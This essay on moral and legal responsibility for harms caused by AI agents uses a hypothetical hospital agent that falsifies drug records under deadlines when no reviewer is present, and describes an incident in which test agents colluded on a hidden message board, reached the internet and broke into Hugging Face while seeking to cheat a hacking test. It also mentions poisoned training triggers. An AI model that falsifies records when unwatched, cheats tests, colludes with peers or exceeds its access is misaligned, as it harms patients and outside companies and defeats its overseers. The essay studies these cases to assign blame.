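In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harms for which nobody is responsible, and in 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that rejects their conclusion, reports that they rely on a condition about control. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

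1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she could still influence the events leading to it after she set them in motion.
2. Once a learning machine is at work, nobody can influence its particular decisions.
3. So no human being is to blame for harm that comes from those decisions.
4. The machine isn't to blame either.
5. So nobody is to blame.

Step 2 is partly true. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, explain that the rules of a learning system form inside it, where nobody can trace them. The hospital agent's developer therefore can't decide what the agent writes in each record, but it can decide whether to release the agent, which tasks to allow it and whether someone has to check its work.

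The handbook chapter argues against step 1 with the example of a driver who has an epileptic seizure and injures a cyclist. She couldn't control the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew about her condition and chose to drive. An army officer who arms a child soldier is likewise responsible if the child kills civilians, even though the officer couldn't control what the child did with the gun.

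Step 4 is open to dispute too, as Altehenger and colleagues' argument about the ruthless taxi showed. But blaming the agent wouldn't excuse the people who released it.

The chapter also argues that a responsibility gap, if there were one, might not matter much. If the point of blame is prevention, a programmer can often repair the system without anyone being punished. If the point is to affirm the victim's worth, a funeral can do that. This isn't very reassuring, because a funeral gives a company no reason to test its next agent more carefully.

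### What do the makers have to foresee?

The driver with epilepsy didn't foresee this particular seizure, but she knew she was prone to them, and that seems to be enough for blame. Whether a defender of the gap can excuse makers because they couldn't have foreseen the harmful act depends on what blame requires them to foresee. If it requires foreseeing the particular act, such as a false entry for one patient's insulin at ten past three on a Tuesday morning, there will almost always be a gap. If it requires foreseeing only the disposition to make such entries when there is a deadline and no reviewer, there is a gap only when the makers couldn't reasonably have discovered the disposition.

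The handbook chapter takes a view close to the second. The owner of a self-driving car can't predict when or where it will crash, but crashes are a foreseeable kind of accident, and the owner should know this. The chapter allows that a gap in responsibility may remain where the consequences really are unforeseeable.

Makers need to have foreseen more than the possibility of a harm to be to blame for it. Any self-driving car might hit a cyclist, even one that drives far better than people do, so knowing that a car might cause this harm is different from knowing that it is disposed to. The hospital agent's developer could have guessed that the agent would occasionally make a false entry, as a pharmacist might. It matters more whether the developer knew, or should have known, that the rate was one in five when the agent faced a deadline and had no reviewer.

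### A bolting horse and a night porter

English judges have had to answer a similar question about animals. One night in August 1996, three horses broke through two fences around their field in Devon and ran about a mile to a main road, where one crashed into Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. According to the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something had frightened the horses badly, but nobody knows what. Mirvahedy claimed that the owners, the Henleys, had not fenced the field properly. The trial judge rejected this, which left the question of whether the Henleys had to pay even though they weren't at fault.

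Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is liable for any damage it does, even if he takes every precaution and doesn't realise that it is dangerous. The keeper of a domesticated animal, such as a horse, is liable if three conditions hold:

- The animal was likely to cause that kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
- This was due to characteristics that the species doesn't normally have, or has only "at particular times or in particular circumstances".
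- The keeper knew about those characteristics.

Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reports that the House of Lords held the Henleys liable, by three votes to two, as keepers of a horse that bolted in terror. A tendency to bolt counts towards liability even though it is normal for horses, because they show it only when something has seriously alarmed them. The Henleys didn't have to foresee that night's stampede to be liable.

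A keeper can be liable without knowing how the individual animal tends to behave. In *Welsh v Stokes and Another* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that it is enough to know that horses in general behave as this one did in the same circumstances. But the circumstances that make horses behave that way have to be present. The High Court's *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022) describes an earlier case in which a ridden horse moved into a passing car although nothing had severely frightened it. The Court of Appeal found nobody liable, because the horse hadn't been likely to cause such damage in those circumstances.

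If the same rule covered software, the hospital agent would be more like a horse than a tiger. A keeper who knew about its disposition would be liable for harm from the 20 false entries it made under a deadline with no reviewer, but perhaps not for harm from the one false entry it made in the other 900 tasks.

The Act also excuses the keeper if the injured person voluntarily accepted the risk. In the High Court's *Bodey v Hall* (2011), a groom suffered a severe head injury when a startled horse shot forward and tipped the trap she was riding in. The judge found that, as an experienced horsewoman, she had fully appreciated this risk. A hospital that had read the developer's test results might likewise have accepted the risk, but a patient who doesn't know that software is ordering the drugs would not have.

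The Henleys had to pay, but nobody has to think worse of them for owning a horse. Lord Nicholls, one of the judges, mentioned an argument on each side. People who choose to keep an animal they know can be dangerous should perhaps bear the risk, but the risks of ordinary animals may be ones that everyone should accept as part of normal life. He left the choice between them to Parliament. Neither argument implies that the keeper did anything wrong, so the keeper rule shows only that knowing about a disposition can be enough to make someone pay for a particular harm.

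The rule that American courts call negligent hiring is closer to blame because, unlike the Henleys, an employer who hires negligently is at fault. Under this rule, an employer can be liable for harm an employee does if the employer knew, or should have found out, that the employee was likely to do that kind of harm in the job.

Suppose a hospital hires a night porter it knows was fired from his last job for stealing from sleeping patients when he was alone on the ward. If he steals again, the hospital is to blame, even if it didn't know which patient he would steal from. His excellent record on day shifts doesn't excuse the hospital, because it put him on nights. Similarly, a developer is to blame if it knows its agent behaves badly under deadlines and releases it for tasks with deadlines without requiring a reviewer.

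### Measuring the blame

Neither rule gives a degree of blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define one that runs from 0 to 1. It depends on how much more likely the harm was, given what someone did, than it would have been if they had done something else, with a discount if the alternative would have cost more:

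degree of blameworthiness = (p − q) × (N − k) / N

Here p is the probability of the harm given what the person did, and q is its probability under the alternative. If q is higher than p, the difference counts as zero. k is the extra cost of the alternative, or zero if it costs no more. N is a number larger than the cost of any alternative, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective. The person's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest result for any alternative.

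In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to survive if Bob sacrificed himself, so p − q is 1. But Bob's blameworthiness can still be close to zero, because saving Tom would have killed him.

Suppose the hospital agent's developer could have made it send every order with a deadline to a reviewer, which would have cut the false entries in those 100 tasks from 20 to 2. In each task, the chance of a false entry that harms a patient would have fallen from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. The developer's degree of blameworthiness for harm in that task, before any discount for cost, is the difference, 0.018. Over the 100 tasks, reviews would have prevented 1.8 expected harms. Counting the one false entry elsewhere, the total would have fallen from 2.1 expected harms to 0.3.

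The figure of 1.8 is the number of harms that the developer could have expected to prevent. It isn't a degree of blameworthiness, which can't exceed 1. To get a degree, we could instead use the chance that false entries injure at least one patient in the 1,000 tasks. If the entries cause injuries independently of one another, this chance is 89 percent with 21 false entries and 27 percent with three, which gives a degree of 0.62. The same decision therefore scores 0.018 or 0.62, depending on which outcome we consider, so the measure is better for comparing decisions than for stating how much blame someone deserves.

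Now suppose that each review takes six minutes and the developer would have had to pay for it. The 100 reviews would take ten hours. If N is 100 hours, the blame falls by a tenth, from 0.62 to 0.56. If N is 20 hours, it falls by half, to 0.31. When patients may be injured, it would be hard to defend a value of N at which ten hours of work halves the blame.

Developers might also argue that someone else would have done the same harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case in which Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. On their account, if this was certain, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is zero, even though he intended to kill Smith. They find this reasonable, partly because nobody could be so sure in more realistic cases.

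A developer could argue in the same way that the hospital would otherwise have bought a rival's agent with the same flaw. At best, this is a defense of selling the agent but not of leaving out the reviews, because the hospital could have bought the same agent with reviews included.

### Not knowing what one should have known

The calculation so far uses the agent's true rates of falsification. Suppose the developer never tested tasks with a deadline and no reviewer, and assumed that the agent falsified one entry in 900 in all tasks. It would then have expected 0.11 false entries in the 100 deadline tasks. It would also have expected reviews that removed nine tenths of these to prevent only about 0.01 harms, when the true figure was 180 times as high.

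If blame depended on what developers believed, they could escape nearly all of it by not testing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use two examples to show how to avoid this result. A man drives after several bottles of beer, believing that an accident is unlikely, and runs over a pedestrian. A doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warning about patients with a certain heart condition, and a patient who has it dies. We should judge the doctor by the risk he would have believed in if he had read the warning, not the risk he did believe in. Philosophers call it culpable ignorance when someone is to blame for not knowing something.

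What the developer should have believed depends on which tests it should have run. One in ten of the agent's tasks has a deadline and no reviewer, so anyone who asked the pharmacists about their work would have heard about such tasks. Twenty tests under these conditions would have produced at least one false entry about 99 percent of the time, whereas 100 tests on the other tasks would have produced none 89 percent of the time. The agent's dishonesty is easy to miss because it is honest in ordinary conditions, which is a reason to test it in other conditions as well.

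A developer that ran the twenty tests and saw no false entries would have a much better excuse. About one developer in a hundred would be this unlucky, and it wouldn't be to blame for its ignorance unless it had other reasons to be suspicious.

Some triggers are much harder to guess. A developer that didn't know about a few poisonous fish recipes in its training data would have had little reason to test questions about fishing trips. It may know, from experiments like those of Dubiński and colleagues, that models can acquire unexpected triggers, but not know what will trigger its own model.

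Such general knowledge can still justify general precautions. If hospital staff checked 100 random entries against the shelves, they would find about two false ones on average, nearly always from tasks with a deadline and no reviewer. The check would have to be unexpected, because the agent behaves better when it has a reviewer. A developer that gave the hospital no way to make such checks could be to blame for harm from a trigger it couldn't have guessed.

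Some harms may remain that no reasonable test or check would have prevented, and for these there may be a real responsibility gap. But once staff trace a harm to the disposition, the makers know about the disposition and can't plead ignorance if it causes another harm. Verdicchio and Perin would treat AI systems as "dangerous agents lacking morality", which people should suspend, reprogram or even destroy when they pose an objective risk. On this basis, the hospital could take its agent off deadline tasks before anyone had decided who was to blame.

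The measure doesn't distinguish a developer that knew about the 20 false entries from one that only should have known, because the probabilities are the same for both. Most people would blame the first developer more. It expected its agent to injure patients and released it anyway, whereas the second didn't care enough to find out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately, but their definition doesn't distinguish the two either, because neither developer intended the injuries. Both would have released the agent just as readily if false entries were harmless. The developers differ in quality of will, and one that avoids a test because it suspects what the test would show is closer to the first than to the second.

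### Do the averted harms excuse the others?

The developer could say that patients are better off with the agent, since it is expected to prevent 3 harms and cause 2.1. But the developer had other options. The table assumes, as before, that staff would not falsify anything and that 3 of the 30 dosing errors occur in the tasks with a deadline and no reviewer.

| Option | Harms from dosing errors that staff miss | Harms from false entries | Total |
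|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent in all tasks, no added reviews | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Agent in the other 900 tasks only | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Agent in all tasks, deadline tasks reviewed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The net benefit is a good answer to the objection that the developer should never have released the agent, but not to the objection that the developer should have added reviews, because the agent would have caught the same dosing errors with them. Even if no reviewer was available, the developer could have kept most of the benefit by withholding the agent from the 100 tasks.

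Makers who know what triggers the bad disposition can often use the good one without it. They would have a stronger excuse for what the bad disposition causes if the two were inseparable, for example if the shortcuts that produced false entries also gave the agent time to catch dosing errors.

A net benefit can also conceal harm to some patients. In the 100 tasks, the agent is expected to prevent 0.3 harms and cause 2, so the patients in those tasks would be better off without it. Nearly all the benefit goes to other patients. If every patient faced the same mix of tasks over time, each might reasonably accept the arrangement. But if the tasks without a reviewer were mostly on one night ward, the patients there would have a legitimate complaint, even if the agent reduced harm across the hospital as a whole.

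Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assign blame for particular outcomes, which is another reason not to subtract one total from the other. In one of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it can't save five of them, but it reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 20 percent. Someone who doesn't pull the lever isn't to blame for the five deaths, but is to some degree to blame for the sixth. Similarly, the developer can be to blame for a patient going without a drug, even if its agent helped someone else.

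But their measure has to be applied carefully here, because scrapping the agent would have prevented every false entry. If we ignored the agent's benefits, the developer would seem even more blameworthy for not scrapping it than for leaving out the reviews. We can avoid this by also counting the 3 harms from missed dosing errors that scrapping it would have led to. The agent's benefits then help determine which alternatives the developer should have chosen, but they don't cancel the blame for rejecting a better one.

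### Luck

Suppose two hospitals use the agent without added reviews, and each gets 21 false entries in 1,000 tasks. One has no injuries and the other has five. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, the developer is equally blameworthy in both cases, because blameworthiness depends on what it was reasonable to believe beforehand. Under the Animals Act, courts must also judge without hindsight how likely severe injury was, but a keeper is liable only if the animal does damage.

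Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2008 study by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, which found that people judge how wrong an act is largely by what the person believed and intended, but also consider what happened when they decide on punishment. People would therefore probably think the developer equally careless in both cases but want to punish it more for the five injuries. One can treat the second case differently without blaming the developer more, because five people need compensation and their injuries may be a sign that false entries are more dangerous than anyone thought.

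Luck also makes less difference to a developer than to a single hospital. If 1,000 hospitals have the same record, they will have 21,000 false entries and an expected 2,100 injuries. If the injuries are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be between 1,900 and 2,300. A hospital with five injuries can say it was unlucky, but the developer released an agent that was practically certain to injure about 2,100 people.

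### Credit for good outcomes

The developer may also deserve some credit when its agent averts harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of praiseworthiness as well as blameworthiness. To assess blame, they compare what someone did with every alternative, but to assess praise, they compare it only with a default, typically doing nothing or doing what people expect. Otherwise Bob would deserve praise for Tom's survival whenever he didn't shoot him. They also require that the person intended the good outcome, and they think people deserve more praise when the good act requires a greater sacrifice.

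These differences can all reduce the developer's credit. If hospitals expect any agent that orders drugs to keep honest records, the developer deserves no praise for the 979 honest entries. If the developer built the agent only to place orders, and training happened to make it good at spotting dosing errors, the developer gets no credit for preventing those 3 harms because it didn't intend to prevent them. It can still be to blame for the false entries, although it didn't intend those either. If it designed the agent to catch dosing errors because hospitals would pay for this, it deserves some credit, but probably less than a pharmacist who gave up her evenings to check the same orders.

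One reason for this asymmetry is that a developer that averts harm by accident wasn't trying to help anyone, while one that causes harm through carelessness has failed to take the care it owed patients. But part of the asymmetry comes from the choice of comparison. The developer's decision prevented 0.9 expected harms compared with having no agent, and caused 1.8 compared with adding reviews. Someone could therefore thank the developer for building the agent and also blame it for leaving out the reviews.

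A critic could object that heavy blame and little credit would discourage developers from releasing useful agents. If this developer kept its agent off the market, expected harms to patients would rise from 2.1 to 3. But the developer could avoid most of the blame by adding the reviews or restricting the agent's tasks. The objection is stronger when nobody can separate the bad disposition from the good ones, or when people blame developers as harshly for the 0.3 harms that remain after reviews as for the 1.8 that reviews would have prevented.

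## How should responsibility be divided among everyone involved?

Either the hospital agent's developer or the hospital could have sent every deadline order to a reviewer, and the pharmacists chose which orders had deadlines. Blaming the developer more for a false entry doesn't leave less blame for the others. For example, if two people steal a piano that neither could have lifted alone, each is to blame for the whole theft.

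The total compensation should not depend on how many people were at fault. If an injured patient is owed 30,000 euros, the payments should add up to 30,000 euros.

### Two versions of the same night

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that doesn't have to add up to one:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what this party did. A party that didn't help cause the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0.

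Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, a voter could change the result only if five others switched sides first, making the score 6 to 5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the score is already 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to about 1.8 in the first election and 6 in the second.

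Suppose the agent in the hospital made a false entry after a pharmacist gave the order a deadline and the ward manager skipped the review. If the agent would have made an honest entry had either of them acted differently, k is 0 for both, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The developer also has a degree of 1 if it could have trained the agent not to falsify records.

In another version, the people do the same things, but either a deadline or a missing reviewer is enough to make the agent falsify this entry. The pharmacist could have prevented the false entry only if the manager had also arranged a review, so k is 1 and the pharmacist's degree is 1/2. The manager's degree is also 1/2, by the same reasoning. The developer's degree is still 1, because neither trigger would have led to the false entry without the disposition.

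Chockler and Halpern mention the Shapley value, from game theory, as a possible refinement whose shares do add up to one. To calculate them, we add the contributions one at a time in every possible order and count how often each one completes the conditions for the false entry. The table leaves out the agent's own share.

| Party | Degree, both triggers needed | Shapley share | Degree, either trigger enough | Shapley share |
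|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Pharmacist | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ward manager | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the three parties split the 30,000 euros by Shapley share, each would pay 10,000 in the first version. In the second, the developer would pay 20,000 and the other two 5,000 each. The Shapley split is a reasonable starting point for dividing a cost, since an agent with a wider trigger leaves the people around it less able to prevent harm.

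Either set of numbers would be a strange measure of blame, though, because the pharmacist and the manager behaved identically in both versions and may not have known which kind of agent they had. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure.

### Knowledge and fault

Chockler and Halpern distinguish a person's degree of responsibility from their degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility they should expect to have, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of them has live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

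Suppose the agent needs both triggers, and the manager has read test results showing that it falsifies one entry in five when both are present. She knows this order has a deadline. If we ignore the rare false entries in other conditions, her degree of blame for a false entry is 0.2. The degree is 0.02 for a pharmacist who has read the same results but expects a reviewer on nine nights out of ten, and 0 for a pharmacist who does not know that deadlines matter.

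The developer therefore has a duty to tell the hospital about the trigger. The developer is still to blame for the disposition after giving this warning, but the hospital then has a chance to prevent the harm and takes on some of the blame if it doesn't try. A manager who leaves the test results unread can't use ignorance as an excuse, because she is to blame for being ignorant.

The measure also leaves out intentions and alternatives, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. Suppose one pharmacist sets a deadline because a patient needs insulin tonight, and another sets one because he wants to leave early. Both can have the same degree of responsibility, although only the second has done anything questionable. Skipping a review that hospital rules require is worse than setting an ordinary deadline, but the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

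Weighting each contribution might help a little. If two people dump 900 and 100 pounds of rubbish on a porch, and either load alone would have broken it, the weighted version of the formula gives them degrees of responsibility of 0.9 and 0.1. It is harder to assign a weight to a contribution such as setting a deadline.

### Who can change what

With a mixed agent, different people control the disposition and the conditions that trigger it. The developer shapes the disposition through training, and can test for it and warn customers about it. The hospital decides where the agent works, what standing instructions it gets and whether anyone reviews its entries. The pharmacists decide what to ask for and how soon they need it.

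A repair by the developer could protect every hospital that uses the agent. A hospital can usually only remove the trigger or mask the disposition, and the false entries may return when the ward is short of staff. But the hospital knows things the developer doesn't, such as which ward has no reviewer at night. Leaving the whole problem to whichever party has the most technical skill is therefore a mistake.

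A user can be the most blameworthy person involved. Suppose a pharmacist notices that the agent works faster when an order has a deadline, learns that this is because it skips stock checks, and starts inventing deadlines to get through her list. She is using the agent's dishonesty to save time, even though she didn't train it or tell it to lie. By contrast, someone who mentioned a fishing trip to one of the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous recipes would have no reason to suspect that they had supplied a trigger.

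Users may also have to answer for an agent's mistakes even when they are hardly to blame. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue that scientists must oversee these agents, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the results. They compare the scientist to a parent whose three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop. The parent may be morally responsible because they have a duty to supervise the child.

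The comparison extends to mixed dispositions. A parent who knows that her usually careful child grabs things when he is tired has less excuse for taking him into a china shop at bedtime. She can also see what the child is doing, while many users can't see what their agent is doing. Resnik and colleagues admit that researchers may not know all the decisions an autonomous agent has made. A hospital that expects its pharmacists to answer for the agent's entries should at least let them see the log.

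### Responsibility without fault

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi considers harms that arise from many interactions, none of which is good or bad in itself. The people and programs involved form a network, and he proposes that everyone in it who contributed to the harm should by default bear full responsibility, whatever they intended, though this default can be overridden.

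Floridi borrows partly from strict liability, the kind of legal rule that made the Henleys pay for the damage their horse did. He also borrows from backpropagation, which trains a neural network by tracing an error in its output back through the network and adjusting the parts that contributed to it. If everyone involved knows that they will share responsibility for a bad result, they have a reason to change what they do before it happens.

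On this approach, the pharmacist, the manager and the developer would all start with full responsibility in both versions of the hospital case. The pharmacist couldn't halve hers by pointing out that the missing reviewer would have been enough. This is useful for preventing the next false entry, because it gives all three a reason to look for ways to stop it.

Starting with equal responsibility for everyone in the network is less useful for deciding whom to resent. A pharmacist who set an ordinary deadline and one who invented deadlines would begin with the same responsibility, so we would need some other basis for distinguishing them. It is also unclear where the network ends, since the supplier whose van was late contributed to the shortage, and so did the person who parked in front of the van.

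The approach fits best when every contribution is innocent. In the hospital, somebody could have found the agent's bad disposition, so it isn't enough to say that everyone contributed. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article, goes to the other extreme. It treats ethical failures involving AI as failures of human design and governance, and places moral responsibility entirely with people and institutions. That avoids blaming a program in place of its makers, but leaves open which people are to blame and how much.

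### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and assigned the tasks, so it was the developer, deployer and user. In August it published an account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risks, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

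The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone. Some found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

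Some of the dispositions behind the attack would have been good in other circumstances. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. METR found that some agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Other agents refused. One agent hesitated over whether to run code on a real company's systems, and another agent's "GO" post prompted it to go ahead.

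OpenAI supplied other triggers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these unsolved ones. OpenAI had also left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. When it later tested a model with its usual product instructions and software, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The weights hadn't changed, so whoever chose the conditions greatly influenced whether the model acted on its disposition.

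With so many agents, each one's degree of responsibility can be tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 700 agents would have been enough for the attack. One agent's participation would have changed the outcome only if 600 others had stayed out, so its degree of responsibility would be 1/601. Its conduct isn't proportionately less bad, because an agent that helps with an attack it recognises as unethical shows the same disregard whether it has one accomplice or 699.

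Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI has said that its models had no malicious intent. That may be true, but the taxi that runs a man over to save time isn't malicious either. If the agents can be blamed at all, and if their written reasoning fairly reflects what moved them, they would be to blame for caring too little about whose systems they were breaking into.

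### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in the hacking test that were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. Staff repaired the system, and testing resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't understand at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

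If stopping the tests for good at any of these points would have prevented the attack, each decision not to stop them has a degree of responsibility of 1. The staff on duty in June are then no less responsible because colleagues missed another chance in July, just as neither piano thief is less responsible because of the other. Repairs alone might not have prevented the attack, since the agents found a new way onto the internet one day after testing resumed.

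Individuals could be much less to blame than the company. Someone who saw only the June alarm may have had little reason to expect an attack on another business. But if a company can know things as a group, OpenAI knew more than any one of these people. A company shouldn't escape blame just because its warnings were spread across several teams.

OpenAI accepted that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to it. In its shorter account, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which concedes that somebody failed to do what they ought to have done, but its technical report says only that they "could have".

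OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This suggests that monitoring could have prevented it, but the estimate is OpenAI's own, and staff don't always stop a test when they get a warning, as the June alarm showed. METR and Redwood Research didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or how training produced the behaviour, which were outside the agreed scope. The public account of what OpenAI's staff knew therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

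Others contributed to the attack without being at fault in the same way. The people who wrote the hacking test hadn't meant to include impossible tasks. Hugging Face's systems had flaws that nobody had discovered before. If the break-in couldn't have happened without one of those flaws, leaving that flaw unrepaired has a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as OpenAI's decision to resume testing. Yet hardly anyone would blame Hugging Face as much as OpenAI for the attack.

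### Who has to pay?

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof that they were at fault. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it replaces the previous rules only for products that reach the market after that date.

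A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. Hospitals can be expected to have deadlines, so the hospital agent's 979 honest entries wouldn't by themselves show that it isn't defective. The patient would normally have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely.

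The developer might escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence. The defence would be more plausible for a defect triggered by something obscure, like fishing, than for one triggered by a deadline.

Under the directive, the ward manager's skipped review doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. If two manufacturers are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full 30,000 euros from either without waiting for them to agree on their shares. The one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other.

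A hospital that only uses the agent isn't normally a manufacturer, but it could become one by substantially modifying the agent and putting the new version into use. Otherwise, claims against the hospital depend mostly on national law. Even if the directive had already applied, Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under it, because only natural persons can.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This blocks the legal version of the responsibility gap, in which everyone blames the system.

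But under AB 316, the person suing still has to establish a claim, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to another party's fault. A Californian hospital couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent decided by itself to falsify the record, but it could argue that the developer had never told the hospital what the agent does under a deadline.

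The amount someone pays under either law doesn't measure how much they are to blame. The pharmacist who made up deadlines might pay nothing if her employer or its insurer covered the claim, but her colleagues could still be right to blame her.

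## Where do comparisons with human agents hold, and where do they fail?

If a pharmacist falsified stock checks when she had a deadline and no reviewer, her colleagues would blame her. They would assume that she knew the entry was false, that she could have left it blank and that she would remember being told off. The hospital agent also falsifies stock checks under these conditions, but blaming it on the same grounds would require those assumptions to hold for it too.

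### A test for comparisons

A judgment about a person applies to a machine only if the machine shares the feature that justifies the judgment. Suppose a hospital porter snaps at a visitor at the end of a double shift. People make allowances for him because it is hard to stay patient when tired. If an artificial agent at the hospital were just as rude after its thousandth task, the same allowance wouldn't apply, because the agent doesn't get tired.

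If a comparison fails the test, the opposite verdict doesn't follow, because the agent might have a different excuse, for example that its instructions had got lost in a very long conversation. A verdict can also have several justifications, and some may carry over to the agent while others don't. And a comparison is only as reliable as the verdict it starts from, so if philosophers disagree about the person, they will also disagree about the machine.

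### A child who is still learning

Parents usually go easy on a four-year-old who lies about brushing her teeth, because she only partly understands why lying is wrong. The hospital agent's understanding may also be partial, but in a different way. A young child may be honest with her friends long before she can explain why honesty matters, whereas the agent can explain it fluently and then make a false entry. If immaturity excuses the agent, it must be because its understanding of honesty doesn't guide its actions, and we can learn little about that from how fluently it explains honesty.

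Parents are also patient because they expect the child to grow out of lying, partly thanks to their corrections. This reason doesn't apply to the agent. When its trigger is present, it will keep falsifying one entry in five until someone retrains it or changes the conditions, so a hospital that waited for it to improve on its own would be neglecting its patients.

Comparisons with children can also mislead people about the responsibility of an agent's makers. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) quotes Robert Sparrow's claim that blaming a programmer for what an autonomous weapon does would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Parents are excused partly because a grown child can answer for his own actions, which Sparrow denies the weapon can do, and partly because they can no longer direct him. Neither reason excuses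 a developer that can still retrain or withdraw its agent.

### A trained dog

Sullins, who compared dangerous machines to guard dogs, also points out that when a guide dog does its job well, people praise the dog as well as the trainer. *Probing Networked Agency*, an essay on this comparison, argues that a dog can share in moral responsibility but a machine can't. A dog has tendencies of its own before anyone trains it, and training never quite erases them, whereas people make a machine's entire nature.

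Having tendencies that no human gave it doesn't seem to be what makes an agent morally responsible. A wolf has plenty of such tendencies, and nobody thinks it is morally responsible for killing sheep. The contrast is also less sharp than the essay suggests. The essay cites Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who point out that human coders wrote the instructions in a robot's software. Human coders also wrote the software that trains and runs a language model, but nobody wrote the model's dispositions one by one. When developers begin to train the Assistant, the model can already produce many characters that they didn't design.

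A dog can't grasp that biting is wrong, so people don't morally blame it for a bite. The hospital agent can at least state why a false entry is wrong, so it may have the understanding that the dog lacks. A dog also feels pain and fear, while the agent may feel nothing. Because of these differences, any exemption for the agent needs its own argument.

A dog is a better comparison than a person for showing how one agent can be both reliable and unreliable. A guide dog might ignore food whenever it is in harness and steal sandwiches whenever it isn't. Its owner wouldn't call it a hypocrite, because a hypocrite knows that the same rule applies in both situations, whereas the dog treats the harness only as a cue. If the presence of a reviewer is likewise only a cue for the hospital agent, then it is a mistake to call the agent two-faced, even though the word would fit a pharmacist who behaved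 the same way.

### A psychopath who knows the rules

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) use the philosopher Christian List's minimal notion of an agent, which is something that has states representing how things are and states that motivate it, and can act on both. They assume many AI systems already qualify. Toddlers, psychopaths and many animals also qualify, and Altehenger and Menges think it is at least an open question whether these can be blameworthy.

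The comparison with psychopaths therefore starts from a disputed judgment about whether they are responsible. People who would excuse a psychopath usually do so because he can't care about others, an incapacity that would show wherever caring was needed. If the hospital agent's concern for patients affects what it does in most tasks but lapses under a deadline, the agent is more like an ordinary person with a serious fault than like a psychopath, and the psychopath's excuse doesn't apply to it.

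Catching 30 dosing errors doesn't prove that the agent has this concern. A psychopathic pharmacist might catch dosing errors too, to keep his job. The best evidence would come from cases where helping a patient brought no reward. For example, the agent might warn about an allergy that nobody had asked it to look for, on a night when no one would read the log. Even then, its training might have rewarded such warnings.

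### A subordinate under orders

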